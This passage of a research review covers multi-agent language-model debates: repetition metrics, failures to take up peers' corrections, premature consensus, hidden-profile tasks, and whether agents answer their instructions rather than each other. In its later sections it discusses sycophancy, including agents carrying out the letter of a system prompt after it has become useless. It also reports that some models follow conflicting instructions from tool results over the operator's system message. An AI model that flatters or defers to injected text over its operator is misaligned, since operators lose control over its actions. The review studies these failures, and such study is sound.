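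Lai repeated all 426 debates with an added rule that each turn had to introduce at least one argument, example, causal mechanism, effect on some group or trade-off that had not yet come up. Average similarity fell slightly in all six languages with all three embedding models. In English, it fell by 0.022 with the main model. The number of arguments per turn stayed about the same, so the drop didn't come from agents making fewer arguments.

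Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was not told which prompt the agents had received, also scored the English and Chinese debates from 1 to 10. The extra rule raised the score for developing arguments by 0.90 in English and 0.96 in Chinese. The score for engagement, meaning whether speakers addressed the other side and the unresolved points, rose by 0.70 in English. In Chinese it rose by only 0.10, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. So demanding new material doesn't reliably make agents respond to each other more. The transcripts also grew by 24% in English and 30% in Chinese, which could account for some of the gains if the judge gives longer text higher scores.

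### Why similarity can't identify repetition

A good rebuttal often reuses the words of the claim it attacks. An opponent in the market-street debate might reply that shops would not lose customers who drive, because the car park stays open. This reply could easily score 0.80 against the original claim, as high as the argument that restated it. The score shows that the agent has returned to the subject, but not whether it rebutted the claim or repeated it.

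Lai acknowledges this and tested how much it matters. DeepSeek-Chat sorted 200 pairs of arguments from the most similar tenth of all English and Chinese pairs. It classed 28.5% as redundant restatement, 35.0% as rebuttal or response and 36.5% as refinement or extension. In one clear restatement, GPT-5.5 had argued that the quality of art "can be assessed objectively", and two turns later DeepSeek, on the same side, argued that it "can be evaluated objectively". Human ratings of repetition in a separate set of 200 pairs also correlated only weakly with the similarity scores (rank correlation 0.195, where 1 is a perfect match).

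The problem affects the study's main finding, that Chinese debates have higher similarity than English ones. About 13.7% of Chinese arguments fell into the most similar tenth of the combined set, compared with 6.3% of English ones. But DeepSeek-Chat labeled only 17% of the sampled Chinese pairs as restatements, compared with 40% of the English pairs. Multiplying these figures shows that highly similar restatements are nearly as common in both languages, at about 2.3% of Chinese arguments and 2.5% of English ones. The same calculation for rebuttals gives 5.8% for Chinese and 1.8% for English. Going by these labels, the additional highly similar arguments in Chinese come from agents answering and extending earlier points.

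Lai applies one set of human ratings to both languages and instead estimates about 5 percentage points more substantive repetition in Chinese. The DeepSeek-Chat labels don't settle the question, because they cover only 100 pairs per language and a person checked 20 of the 200 pairs. But they show that a higher similarity score can accompany more uptake.

### What goes wrong in failed debates

Pitre and colleagues studied debates that produced a wrong answer. They ran 7,300 debates on questions in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects, using open models of very different sizes. Of these, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those went beyond the first round. A language model assigned each failed debate one or more labels from a list of 24 main error types.

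The labels closest to parallel monologue were uncommon. Agents ignored or only weakly challenged evidence or reasoning in 156 failed debates (4.9%). In 186 (5.8%), at least one agent contributed little or nothing, for example by repeating others or leaving its answer blank. A debate can have both labels, so the two groups may overlap.

These figures understate how often agents failed to use what others wrote, because the study counts some of those failures under other categories. In 494 failed debates (15.4%), for example, someone supplied a useful correction, contradiction, test result or warning that the agents didn't incorporate. The study classifies this as a failure of recovery rather than of communication.

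The two most common problems were that agents kept a wrong understanding of the question after a correction or competing view had appeared (62.1% of failed debates) and that they agreed too early without checking the answer (59.6%). New errors peaked in the second round, when agents first read each other's answers. Early agreement is almost the opposite of parallel monologue because the agents' answers depend too much on each other, though the agents may still not respond to each other's reasons.

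To see which errors distinguished failed debates, Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that had reached the right answer. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of these. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but premature consensus appeared in 71% of failures and 20% of successes (after adjusting the failures to the same mix of tasks). Communication errors were more common in successful debates (34.6%) than in failed ones (18.4%).

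That last result doesn't show that ignoring each other helps, because the failures and successes were labelled with different prompts. The researchers asked for an explanation of what had gone wrong in the failed debates, but for the successful ones they asked for any errors without revealing the outcome. They think the second prompt picked up minor lapses that the first missed. The difference in prompts may also inflate the opposite contrast in failures of recovery, which appeared in 94% of wrong debates and 37% of right ones. Some of the labels in that group refer to the correct final answer, so a debate that ended wrongly was always more likely to receive them.

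Access to evidence affected failures more than how the team was organised. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, retrieving supporting documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures.

### Talking past each other as a criterion

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, define a good debate partly as one in which participants consider and respond to each other's arguments "rather than speaking past one another", and don't silence a view just because only a minority holds it. They tested teams of three or four agents on logic puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies or may do either. After proposing a full solution, the agents discussed one character at a time and could revise their answer for that character before moving on.

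Agents often revised their answers here. On puzzles with four characters, individual agents' accuracy rose from 35.3% to 77.1%, a very different result from the one on Qian's opinion questions. A puzzle has an answer that agents can check, so one agent can use a good argument to show another that it is wrong. But the agents also got a second chance to reason, this time about one character at a time, which may also have helped. Measuring how much peers contributed would require a reflection control, in which agents answer again without seeing their peers' replies.

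Correcting a mistake was much harder when the majority shared it. Agents that began a round in a wrong majority ended it with the right answer in 34.4% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% on GPT-5 mini. The rate for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 3.6% in one team. Agents that began in a correct majority ended correct at least 97% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to majority pressure, but a weak model may also stay wrong because it can't solve the puzzle. The rare cases in which agents abandoned a wrong majority answer contributed most to the team's final accuracy.

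The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of the agents' reasons. Agents that acted in line with highly rated reasons, their own or a peer's, ended up correct more than 90% of the time. When they went against such reasons, most of the models were correct less than 55% of the time. This comes closer to measuring uptake than counting changed answers does, although sound reasons usually support the right answer anyway.

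So despite the criterion, the study provides little evidence on whether the agents spoke past one another. It measures engagement mostly by who changed an answer and when, which tracks revision rather than whether agents took up each other's points. A direct test would have to mark which earlier point each agent answered in each message.

### Drift and convergence in long exchanges

Most of these debates are short, so problems that build up slowly would not show up in them. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues let two models continue each other's text for 25 turns, with two outputs per turn. Of 50 conversations, 35 fell into repetition. One began with a sentence about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops and ended with lists of local places the speaker liked to visit. Some of the other 15 wandered far from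 the opening subject, sometimes jumping to computer code or numerical data.

This is weak evidence about current agents. The models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, were base versions, not yet trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. They had no task, and each saw only the other's last output, at most 50 tokens long. The study also has no comparison in which one model continues its own text, so the loops may have little to do with having a partner. It does show that replies can depend strongly on the previous message without forming a conversation, since two models in a loop follow each other's words closely and add nothing.

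Structured debates offer only indirect evidence on drift. In 790 of the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied (24.6%), the answer changed over the rounds without a clear reason in the evidence. Of the agents that had gone back and forth between answers, 10.4% later misread the question, about 1.4 times the rate in comparable debates. In a small trial with 20 motions, Lai found no clear improvement in argument quality between the fourth and eighth turns, but the judge's scores were already so high at turn four that they had little room to rise.

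### From three agents to seven

Most of the debates described here have two to four agents, so they provide little evidence about large groups. Wu and colleagues found higher accuracy with four agents than with three, but the fourth was the strongest model available, so the gain could have come from that model's ability rather than the group's size.

Pitre and colleagues found that moving from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, even though the larger teams included additional and sometimes bigger models. Reasoning errors became less common, but teams more often failed to find an answer after an agent had abstained, and they more often overrode a correct minority. With three agents, the group adopted an initially correct minority's answer in 7.9% of debates and overrode it in 11.4%. With seven, the figures were 2.5% and 17.7%. The correct minority therefore prevailed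 about 41% of the time in the small teams and 12% in the large ones. Part of this decline is to be expected, since one agent out of seven faces six others rather than two.

Empty contributions also became more frequent, appearing in 14.7% of failed debates with seven agents, compared with 4.4% of the rest. More agents mean more chances that at least one will contribute nothing, but that alone probably doesn't explain the increase. If the 4.4% came entirely from teams of three and every agent were equally and independently likely to write an empty message, about 10% of seven-agent debates would contain one. The tasks and models also differed between team sizes, so the larger group didn't necessarily cause the remaining gap.

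Fay and colleagues found that people shifted from dialogue to serial monologue as group size rose from five to ten, and a team of seven agents falls within that range. But the labels in the agent study apply to whole debates, so they can't show whether agents in the larger teams also shifted from answering particular peers to addressing the group.

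## The view that agents lose or misuse what others said

In some of the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents never used a correction that one of them had supplied. One explanation is that language models handle the text in their context badly. An agent can't answer an objection that it fails to find among dozens of messages. If it attributes the objection to the wrong speaker, it may rebut an agent that agrees with it. It may also fail to combine facts from two different agents, even after reading both.

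The strongest point in favor of this view is that it explains why parallel monologue reads so well. A model needs only the question and its own instructions to write a fluent message, so an agent that has lost track of the discussion will still produce one. If the view is right, agents should start to use what the others wrote when they receive the same messages in a better form or get more room to reason about them.

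### Room in the context

The simplest version of the view, that the conversation doesn't fit, fails for most debates. Models count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose ten agents take turns for five rounds and write 200 tokens each time. The last speaker then has 49 earlier messages to read:

(10 × 5 − 1) × 200 = 9,800 tokens

That is less than 8% of the 128,000-token limit that *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set for the three open models it tested. The total amount read grows faster than the transcript, because every speaker reads everything before its turn. Over all 50 turns, the agents in this example read 245,000 tokens. Developers therefore have a reason to shorten even transcripts that fit easily within the limit.

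*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a program does this. The agents, mostly running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, each organised up to 20 meetings at once and had to propose new times after two rounds of replies. At 20 meetings, about 11% of the times proposed by agents with the full history had already been rejected by somebody. These agents did almost as well as agents that received exactly the conversation they needed, but read 10.5 times as many tokens. When the program kept only a small memory and dropped the oldest messages, 97% of proposals repeated a rejected time.

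The program had deleted these refusals, so the organisers hadn't ignored them. The memory limits were severe, at 1,500 tokens or less, so an ordinary debate should rarely run into this problem. If a debate keeps the whole transcript, the claim has to be that the model makes too little use of text that is still in its context.

### What a message has to carry

An agent can only use what the messages it reads contain, so *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates three requirements. Sufficiency means that the form of the messages preserves the information the group needs. Selection means that the sender picks the relevant evidence, and utilization means that the recipient uses it correctly.

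Their example of insufficiency involves two agents and an order for a connector. One agent knows which of two equally common types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type the warehouse delivered. Each agent should estimate a 50% chance that the two match, whichever type it knows about. Someone who receives only these estimates learns nothing about whether the order was filled correctly, though knowing both connector types would settle the question.

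Chu and Shen measure the damage with log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened:

reporting loss = lowest expected log loss from the reports − lowest expected log loss from all the evidence

A forecast of 50% has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, whichever way the order turns out. A certain, correct forecast has a loss of 0. The reporting loss is the difference, about 0.693, which equals all the information that could have been learned.

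Sharing probabilities works much better when the agents' pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose three agents each read a different sensor, each right 70% of the time, on a machine that is as likely to be faulty as not. Two sensors indicate a fault and one doesn't. The odds of a fault are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or a probability of 70%. A reader who receives only the agents' estimates (70%, 70% and 30%) can reach the same answer as one who sees the sensor readings.

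In a harder version of the connector task, which added capacity and temperature ratings, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Both main models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, had reported exactly the right probabilities, so neither had misread or miscalculated anything. Agents in a debate that exchange only verdicts and confidence scores may face the same problem, however well they read.

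To test selection, Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual listing 16 or 64 error codes, each marked as needing service or not. Another agent knew which code had come up. Their messages could total at most 64 tokens. When the second agent named the code first, both models answered all 100 cases correctly. When a fixed rule sent as much of the manual as would fit, regardless of which code had come up, the agent reading it got 74 right.

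Asking first helped because space was short, so this result doesn't show that asking is always better than sending everything. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the whole manual fit and the score rose to 100 without any questions. A more compact notation fit the whole manual into 64 tokens, and the larger model then answered all 50 sampled cases correctly. The benefit also depends on the agent asking for what it needs. A smaller Google model, Gemma-4-E4B, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse when it was supposed to ask first (35 right, against 37).

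The test of utilization used a manual with 1,024 entries in the compact notation. Qwen3.5-27B received the complete table every time but answered 3 of 25 cases wrong. When Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens and kept the prompts identical, it answered all 25 correctly. Three errors are few, but they fit the view's prediction, since the model had the complete message and misused it until it had more room to reason. However, finding one entry in a long string of digits is not much like following an argument, and the study tested only small models on compressed messages.

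### Facts that nobody mentions

Social psychologists have long studied groups that fail to pool what they know. In a hidden profile task, members can find the right answer only by combining facts that each holds alone, while the facts they all share favour a wrong answer. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks.

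In one task, four agents decide where to send people in an emergency, and nobody tells them that their information differs. All four know that West City has a bridge and well-supplied hotels, that East Town has a tunnel and a shelter, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out West City. The other two agents hold facts about a supply truck and a fire that together rule out East Town, which leaves North Hill.

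Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 generated most of them, and the researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with only their own share before discussion. Discussion should still have closed the gap, but it mostly didn't. Human groups also fell short on three of the tasks, going from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts.

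Li, Naito and Shirado attribute the gap mainly to agents failing to bring facts up, rather than failing to remember or integrate them. On 18 of the tasks, they had the program add everything an agent knew to its first message, so that all the facts were in the transcript. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is the strongest evidence against the view that agents misuse what others said.

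Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) found much the same with other models in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*. They ran HiddenBench discussions and then asked the same model, in a separate request, to decide from the full transcript, from no notes, or from a list of all the facts.

| Model | Full transcript | No notes | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1% | 33.8% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
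| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25.6% | 35.9% | 89.7% |

With no notes, the models did about as well as random guessing among three options. They did worse with the transcript, probably because the discussions repeated the shared facts, which point to a wrong answer. Agents stated at most 2.4% of private facts in full. This count relies on matching text, so it misses paraphrased facts, but the poor decisions suggest that agents conveyed few useful facts in any form.

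The agents' instructions may have caused some of this silence. The HiddenBench prompt limits each response to one or two sentences, which leaves little room for evidence once an agent has named its choice. When Imel and colleagues asked agents to state their evidence before recommending anything, Llama's decisions from the full transcript became 30.8 points more accurate, while Qwen's showed no detectable change.

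### Facts that arrive and still don't help

The best evidence for misuse comes from tasks where agents have to calculate with what they receive. Liu, Yang and colleagues spread the data for 30 computing problems, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, across teams of 2 to 100 agents. They ran each problem with every combination of six team sizes, three ways of exchanging messages and three models, for a total of 1,620 experiments. The agents decided what to send and to whom.

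The agents exchanged information actively and in fairly sensible patterns. When the team had to find the largest number, for example, nearly all messages went to one agent, which collected the results. But the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of only 36.9%, and the weakest, Qwen3-Next-80B, had 8.2%. The researchers call this a gap between communication and reasoning, and argue that agents gather the information they need but fail to integrate it.

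Some of their evidence for this is weak. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% for partial correctness but only 62.0% for success, and the researchers attribute the difference to failed integration. But an agent can also come close to the right answer when some of the data never reached it, so partial correctness doesn't prove that it had all the data.

The logs are stronger evidence. The published counts imply that the researchers labelled 301 runs, of which 148 were unsuccessful. In 86 of the unsuccessful runs (58%), an agent had received all the data and still computed a wrong answer, in one case 619 instead of 620. But in 112 runs, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others. One such agent had contacted only 28 of 100. The labels overlap, so the two problems often occurred together. Better reading would not fix early submission, because those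 agents failed to wait or ask.

On the easiest problems, a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and given all of a team's data succeeded 96.7% of the time with two agents' worth of data and 20.0% with a hundred agents' worth. Over the same range, the success rate of teams fell from 82.0% to 10.0%. Most of the decline therefore appears without any conversation. This supports the claim that models misuse large amounts of text, but it makes the teams' results less informative about what goes wrong between agents.

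Attribution can also mislead a reader. Imel and colleagues wrote another set of tasks with 12 facts each and listed all the facts for the decision-maker, with tags showing which agents had stated each one. In the hidden-profile arrangement, removing the tags raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points, depending on the model. Shuffling the tags while keeping the facts in the same order raised it by 12.8 points for both Qwen and Llama. The models apparently gave more weight to facts that more agents had stated, even though the researchers had simply given those facts to everyone. But when the widely shared facts were the useful ones, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points.

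Results on the same tasks show why it is hard to shorten a transcript safely. On HiddenBench, Qwen answered correctly 88.2% of the time when the memory kept the facts stated by the fewest agents, compared with 42.1% when it kept a random selection of the same size. But the useful facts in HiddenBench are always private. When Imel and colleagues varied which agents held which facts, the same rule did no better than random selection (64.0% against 64.5%). Keeping the facts that bear on the decision worked better on average, but it did 20 to 32 points worse than the rarity rule in the hidden-profile arrangement, because misleading facts also bear on the decision. Two of the models in this study have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the two DeepSeek models ran with reasoning switched off.

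### Getting lost over several turns

A model may also use information less well when it arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal them a piece at a time. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks only how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the number of snowballs Jay wants, how many Jay can make in an hour and how fast they melt.

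Across more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, Laban and colleagues found that performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split over several turns than when it was given complete. Putting all the pieces into one message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the problem. The models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and neglected the ones in between.

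If agents in a debate behave the same way, each will build on its own opening answer, and much of what its peers write will have little effect. Qian's result for Qwen fits this, since the model became far more confident in an option once its own answer was in the context. But the comparison is imperfect, because a user's later messages add requirements that the model has to meet, whereas a peer's message may be wrong, so an agent may have good reason to keep its own answer.

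Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. They argue that models can still do the task but misunderstand what the user wants, for example by taking a new piece of the instructions as approval of their last guess. Larger models have this problem too. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% with complete instructions but 48.5% when they came in pieces. A memory tool that retrieved earlier facts barely helped GPT-4o-mini, raising its score from 53.6% to 56.5%. When an intermediary model rewrote the conversation as one clear request, GPT-4o-mini scored 73.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 72.6%.

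Liu, Zhu and colleagues also argue that the missing information is absent from the conversation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an unsuccessful conversation in this set-up ends only after the user has revealed every piece. The intermediary worked from the same conversation, plus some rules drawn from five earlier examples per task, and recovered between 55% and 62% of the loss in the three models tested. Much of the information was therefore in the conversation, and the assistant had not used it properly. The two accounts differ mainly over why models misuse what they have read.

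Misreading the purpose of a message may matter more in groups than in chats with one user, because a peer's message often leaves unclear whether it corrects an earlier point, adds to it or starts a new one. An agent that mistakes a correction for an addition will carry on as before, even though it has read every word.

Newer models do only a little better on this test. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team reran the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, with the biggest gains in Python programming. *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75–100% of the loss by having models teach themselves to handle fragmented instructions. This suggests that the weakness is a habit models learn in their usual training rather than a fixed limit on what they can do with a conversation.

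### Stale context

When agents write at the same time, even an agent that reads perfectly works from an outdated transcript. In the ten-agent example, a speaker in the last round would not see the nine messages its peers were writing.

Suppose Ada and Ben discuss the market street on this schedule. In the first round, Ada writes that the shops would lose customers who drive. In the second, Ben points out that the car park stays open, while Ada, writing at the same time, adds figures on how much drivers spend. In the third, Ada has read Ben's correction and drops her objection, while Ben has read her figures and argues against them. Both used everything they had received, but in the log Ben attacks a point that Ada has just given up.

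Delays in delivering messages particularly affect questions. In the experiments by Liu, Yang and colleagues, agents saw the messages from one round only at the start of the next. An agent that asked a question in round one could read the answer in round three at the earliest, and had to act in round two without it. Researchers who measure uptake in such conversations should compare each message with what its author had received by then, not with everything earlier in the log.

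When agents post freely, there are no rounds, but a similar delay arises while a model is thinking. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes how current agents read, think and reply in sequence, although new input may arrive in the meantime. More reasoning should help an agent use what it has read, but in a fast conversation it would also make the reply more out of date. Yakushev and colleagues built software that feeds new input to a model while it is still working, and Qwen models could use the software without special training. Their demonstrations covered video, games and monitoring, so it is unclear how well this would work in a group discussion.

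### Whether better context and more reasoning restore uptake

The evidence that better context helps is mixed. Laban and colleagues had the user repeat every piece of the instruction at the end of the conversation, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 93.0% it scored with the complete instruction. On HiddenBench, Li, Naito and Shirado added an agent that summarised all disclosed information after each round. GPT-4.1 improved from 3.7% to 24.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3% to 71.3%. A summary can only repeat what agents have disclosed, so Gemini's large gain is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that integration was not the problem. Perhaps the summaries helped Gemini's agents use facts they had overlooked, or notice that they held facts nobody had mentioned.

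More reasoning has helped less consistently. It fixed the three misread tables for Qwen3.5-27B. But when Chu and Shen doubled the reasoning limit for the 9B model, its scores on the lookup task stayed the same, whether one agent asked first or a fixed rule sent the entries. In a freer discussion, the agent that knew the error code failed to pass it on in 5 of 50 cases, up from 2. The two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. They wrote longer answers, which gave them more assumptions to build on.

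Changing what agents were required to say helped more than either. Li, Naito and Shirado tried two rounds in which each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Accuracy rose to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though no agent learned that the others held different facts. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) also improved accuracy on hidden profiles across 12 models, using a controller that chose who would speak next and whether to ask that agent for new evidence, a clarification or a challenge.

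Nearly all of these studies measure whether the final answer was right, which depends partly on whether agents use what others said but also on many other factors. A more direct test would give some agents the transcript of a debate and others the same transcript with a list of its unanswered objections, then count how many of those objections each agent's next message addressed. If the list made little difference, poor reading would be an unlikely cause of the drift.

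This view fits best when agents must work precisely with a lot of data, or when a program has cut the transcript. It fits ordinary debates less well, because they are short and because GPT-5.6 agents could use a long history of meeting replies almost as well as a perfect selection from it. It also doesn't easily explain Moltbook, where many comments had no detectable connection to the single short post they were replying to. The Moltbook agent that Dube and colleagues inspected received far more text from its own set-up than from any post, so most of the text competing for its attention came from the set-up, not from other agents.

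## The view that agents answer their instructions instead of each other

Agents may understand each other well enough but treat the conversation as a task they are doing for whoever set them up. Developers train language models to satisfy whoever prompts them, and an agent's instructions come from the person who set it up, not from its peers. An agent told to be a sceptic can comply by raising doubts, and one told to post often can comply by posting. On this view, agents use their peers' messages as material for carrying out their own instructions.

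Suppose that in the market-street debate, Ben has a system prompt to play a sceptic who questions the cost of every proposal. Cleo shows that spare spaces in the car park remove most of the cost. Ben thanks Cleo and asks who will pay for the barriers. This reply satisfies the system prompt, and Ben could have written it whatever Cleo had said.

If this view is right, replacing the peers' messages should change an agent's next message little, while replacing its system prompt should change it a lot. Qian's debates partly fit this prediction, since friendly or hostile instructions greatly changed how much agreement agents reported. But Qian used a different measure to test the effect of removing a peer's argument, so we can't compare the two effects directly.

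### Sycophancy toward a prompt

Researchers usually define sycophancy in relation to a user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes it as agreeing with users even when that isn't warranted. It notes that studies have measured sycophancy in very different ways, from accepting false claims to endorsing what a user did in a personal conflict. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes Cotra's broader 2021 description, in which sycophants want to make you happy in the short term or "satisfy the letter of your instructions" regardless of the consequences.

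The second part of Cotra's description extends to system prompts. Following a system prompt isn't sycophantic in itself, but it becomes so when an agent carries out the wording of an instruction after the conversation has made that useless to the person who wrote it. Ben's operator presumably wanted a sceptic in order to get a better decision, so Ben should raise a doubt and drop it once Cleo has answered it.

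There is some precedent for describing agents as sycophantic toward text rather than toward a person. The benchmark in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) scores how far an agent mirrors or endorses its own memory files instead of answering independently. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) lists "premise endorsement", building on a flawed assumption without examining it. A system prompt can supply such an assumption, such as the claim that closing the street will be expensive.

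The extended definition depends on what the prompt's author wanted, which a conversation log rarely shows. If the owner of a Moltbook agent wants promotional comments under every post, an agent that posts them and ignores everyone else is doing what its owner wants.

### Which prompt wins

In a group, both the system prompt and the latest message prompt the model, and its behavior depends on which one it defers to. An agent that defers to its system prompt keeps performing its role whatever its peers write, which produces parallel monologue. An agent that defers to the latest message follows its partner at the expense of its role. In the extreme case, called echoing, it drops the role and mirrors its partner. A theory that allows both outcomes can explain almost any bad conversation, so it needs to predict which one will occur.

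The labels on messages could push an agent toward answering its instructions or toward answering other agents. According to *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the system label normally marks instructions and persona, the user label outside input, the assistant label the model's own earlier output, and a tool label the results of tool calls. None of these labels is meant for messages from another agent, so those messages usually arrive under the user label, as in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025).

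A model that has learned to treat user messages as requests may accommodate a peer that is only making an argument. Developers also train some models to rank system messages above user messages, and these models may give the same argument less weight than their own roles.

Many debate programs put the peer's words inside a larger request. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026), one user message contains the task, the agent's own previous answer, the peer's answer and an instruction to review both. The agent is invited to use the peer's reasoning but receives only the peer's extracted answer. In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) had agents identify product attributes from pictures and text, and prompted them to treat the other agents' reasoning "as advice" and reconsider. An agent that adopts a peer's answer after such a prompt may be following the prompt rather than responding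 to the peer.

### Moving an instruction without changing its words

The best evidence on labels comes from *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which kept the text of conflicting instructions fixed and varied how it reached the model. In one trial, five sources each specified a different style for naming data fields. For example, the operator's policy in the system message specified camelCase, and a tool result specified capital letters with underscores. Qwen3-8B followed the tool result. The study tested 14 open models, most with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 combinations, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies.

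When two conflicting lines were in the same message, 72–95% of the replies that followed one of them followed the first. When each line had its own message, that share was 23–63%, and more replies followed the second line in 16 of the 26 combinations. So agents may behave differently depending on whether a program puts peers' words in the same message as the task or in a separate one, even if the words are identical.

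Models did not reliably follow the system prompt either. When an operator's instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, Qwen 3 models followed the operator's instruction in 6–17% of cases and Qwen 3.5 models in 12–42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system and developer messages above user messages, followed it in 63% and 76%. Counting replies that followed neither instruction, such as those in which the model took no action, lowers those two figures to 35% and 51%.

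Laddha and colleagues also tested the effect of the label separately from that of position. They put the same line first, either in the real system message or as labelled text in a user message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the line less often when it was in the real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 combinations. In the other tasks, the gpt-oss models followed it more often there, by 11 to 26 points. The chat formats also place tool descriptions in the system message, so the drop in the tool and file tasks may come from the text around the line rather than from the label.

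If these results carry over to conversations, Qwen 3 agents should be more prone to echoing and gpt-oss agents to parallel monologue. That is doubtful, because the experiment used one-line commands that no single reply could satisfy together. A peer's argument usually isn't a command, and an agent can stay a sceptic while answering it.

Another experiment, *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), changed only the labels that show which agent gave each answer. Removing them made agents less likely to let a peer talk them out of a correct answer, but had a smaller effect on how often peers corrected a wrong one. So labels affect how agents treat each other's answers, but the study measured whether agents changed their answers, not whether they took up each other's points.

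Researchers could test how labels affect agents' replies by presenting the same peer message as a user message, a tool result or a quotation inside the task, and counting how often the next message answers its main point. Repeating the test with two different system prompts would show how much the instructions matter compared with the label.

### What happened when Moltbook changed its instructions

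Moltbook provides a natural experiment because agents that use the platform's skill all read the same instruction files. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived versions of these files, dated between 30 January and 5 March 2026, and identified six changes. For most changes, they compared the week before with the week after. The 31 January limit on comments had no visible effect. The table shows the other five changes.

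| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February: check in every 30 minutes, not every four hours | Posts with any comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| 8 February: limits on an agent's first day | Actions per new agent that day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February: no cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| 25 February: a puzzle before posting, looser rules on following | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
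| About 1 March: new checklist | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |
| About 1 March: new checklist | Threads in which the post's author took part | 13.1% | 12.7% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits and explicit steps in the checklist change what agents do, while general advice doesn't. The files had already advised agents to upvote helpful posts, correct wrong ones and welcome newcomers, but this had little effect. If this is right, agents follow only the parts of their instructions that name an action to take now.

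Two of the biggest effects look weaker on closer inspection. The limits of 8 February allowed three posts and 20 comments on the first day, but actions other than posts fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4, far below the limit, while posts hardly changed. The number of new agents nearly tripled at the same time, and within days the platform filled with bulk posts that drew few comments. Many of the newcomers were probably programs that only posted.

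The evidence from the ban on cryptocurrency promotion has a similar problem. Cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that total posts in the community fell from about 59,400 a day to 11,700. Had the share stayed the same, cryptocurrency posts would still have fallen by about 80%, so the ban explains little of the drop.

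The March checklist is the most relevant test, because it made replying to activity on one's own posts the first priority. It also included an instruction not to post just because time had passed. The number of posts halved, but authors were no more likely to take part in their own threads. After the checklist also added upvoting as a step, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

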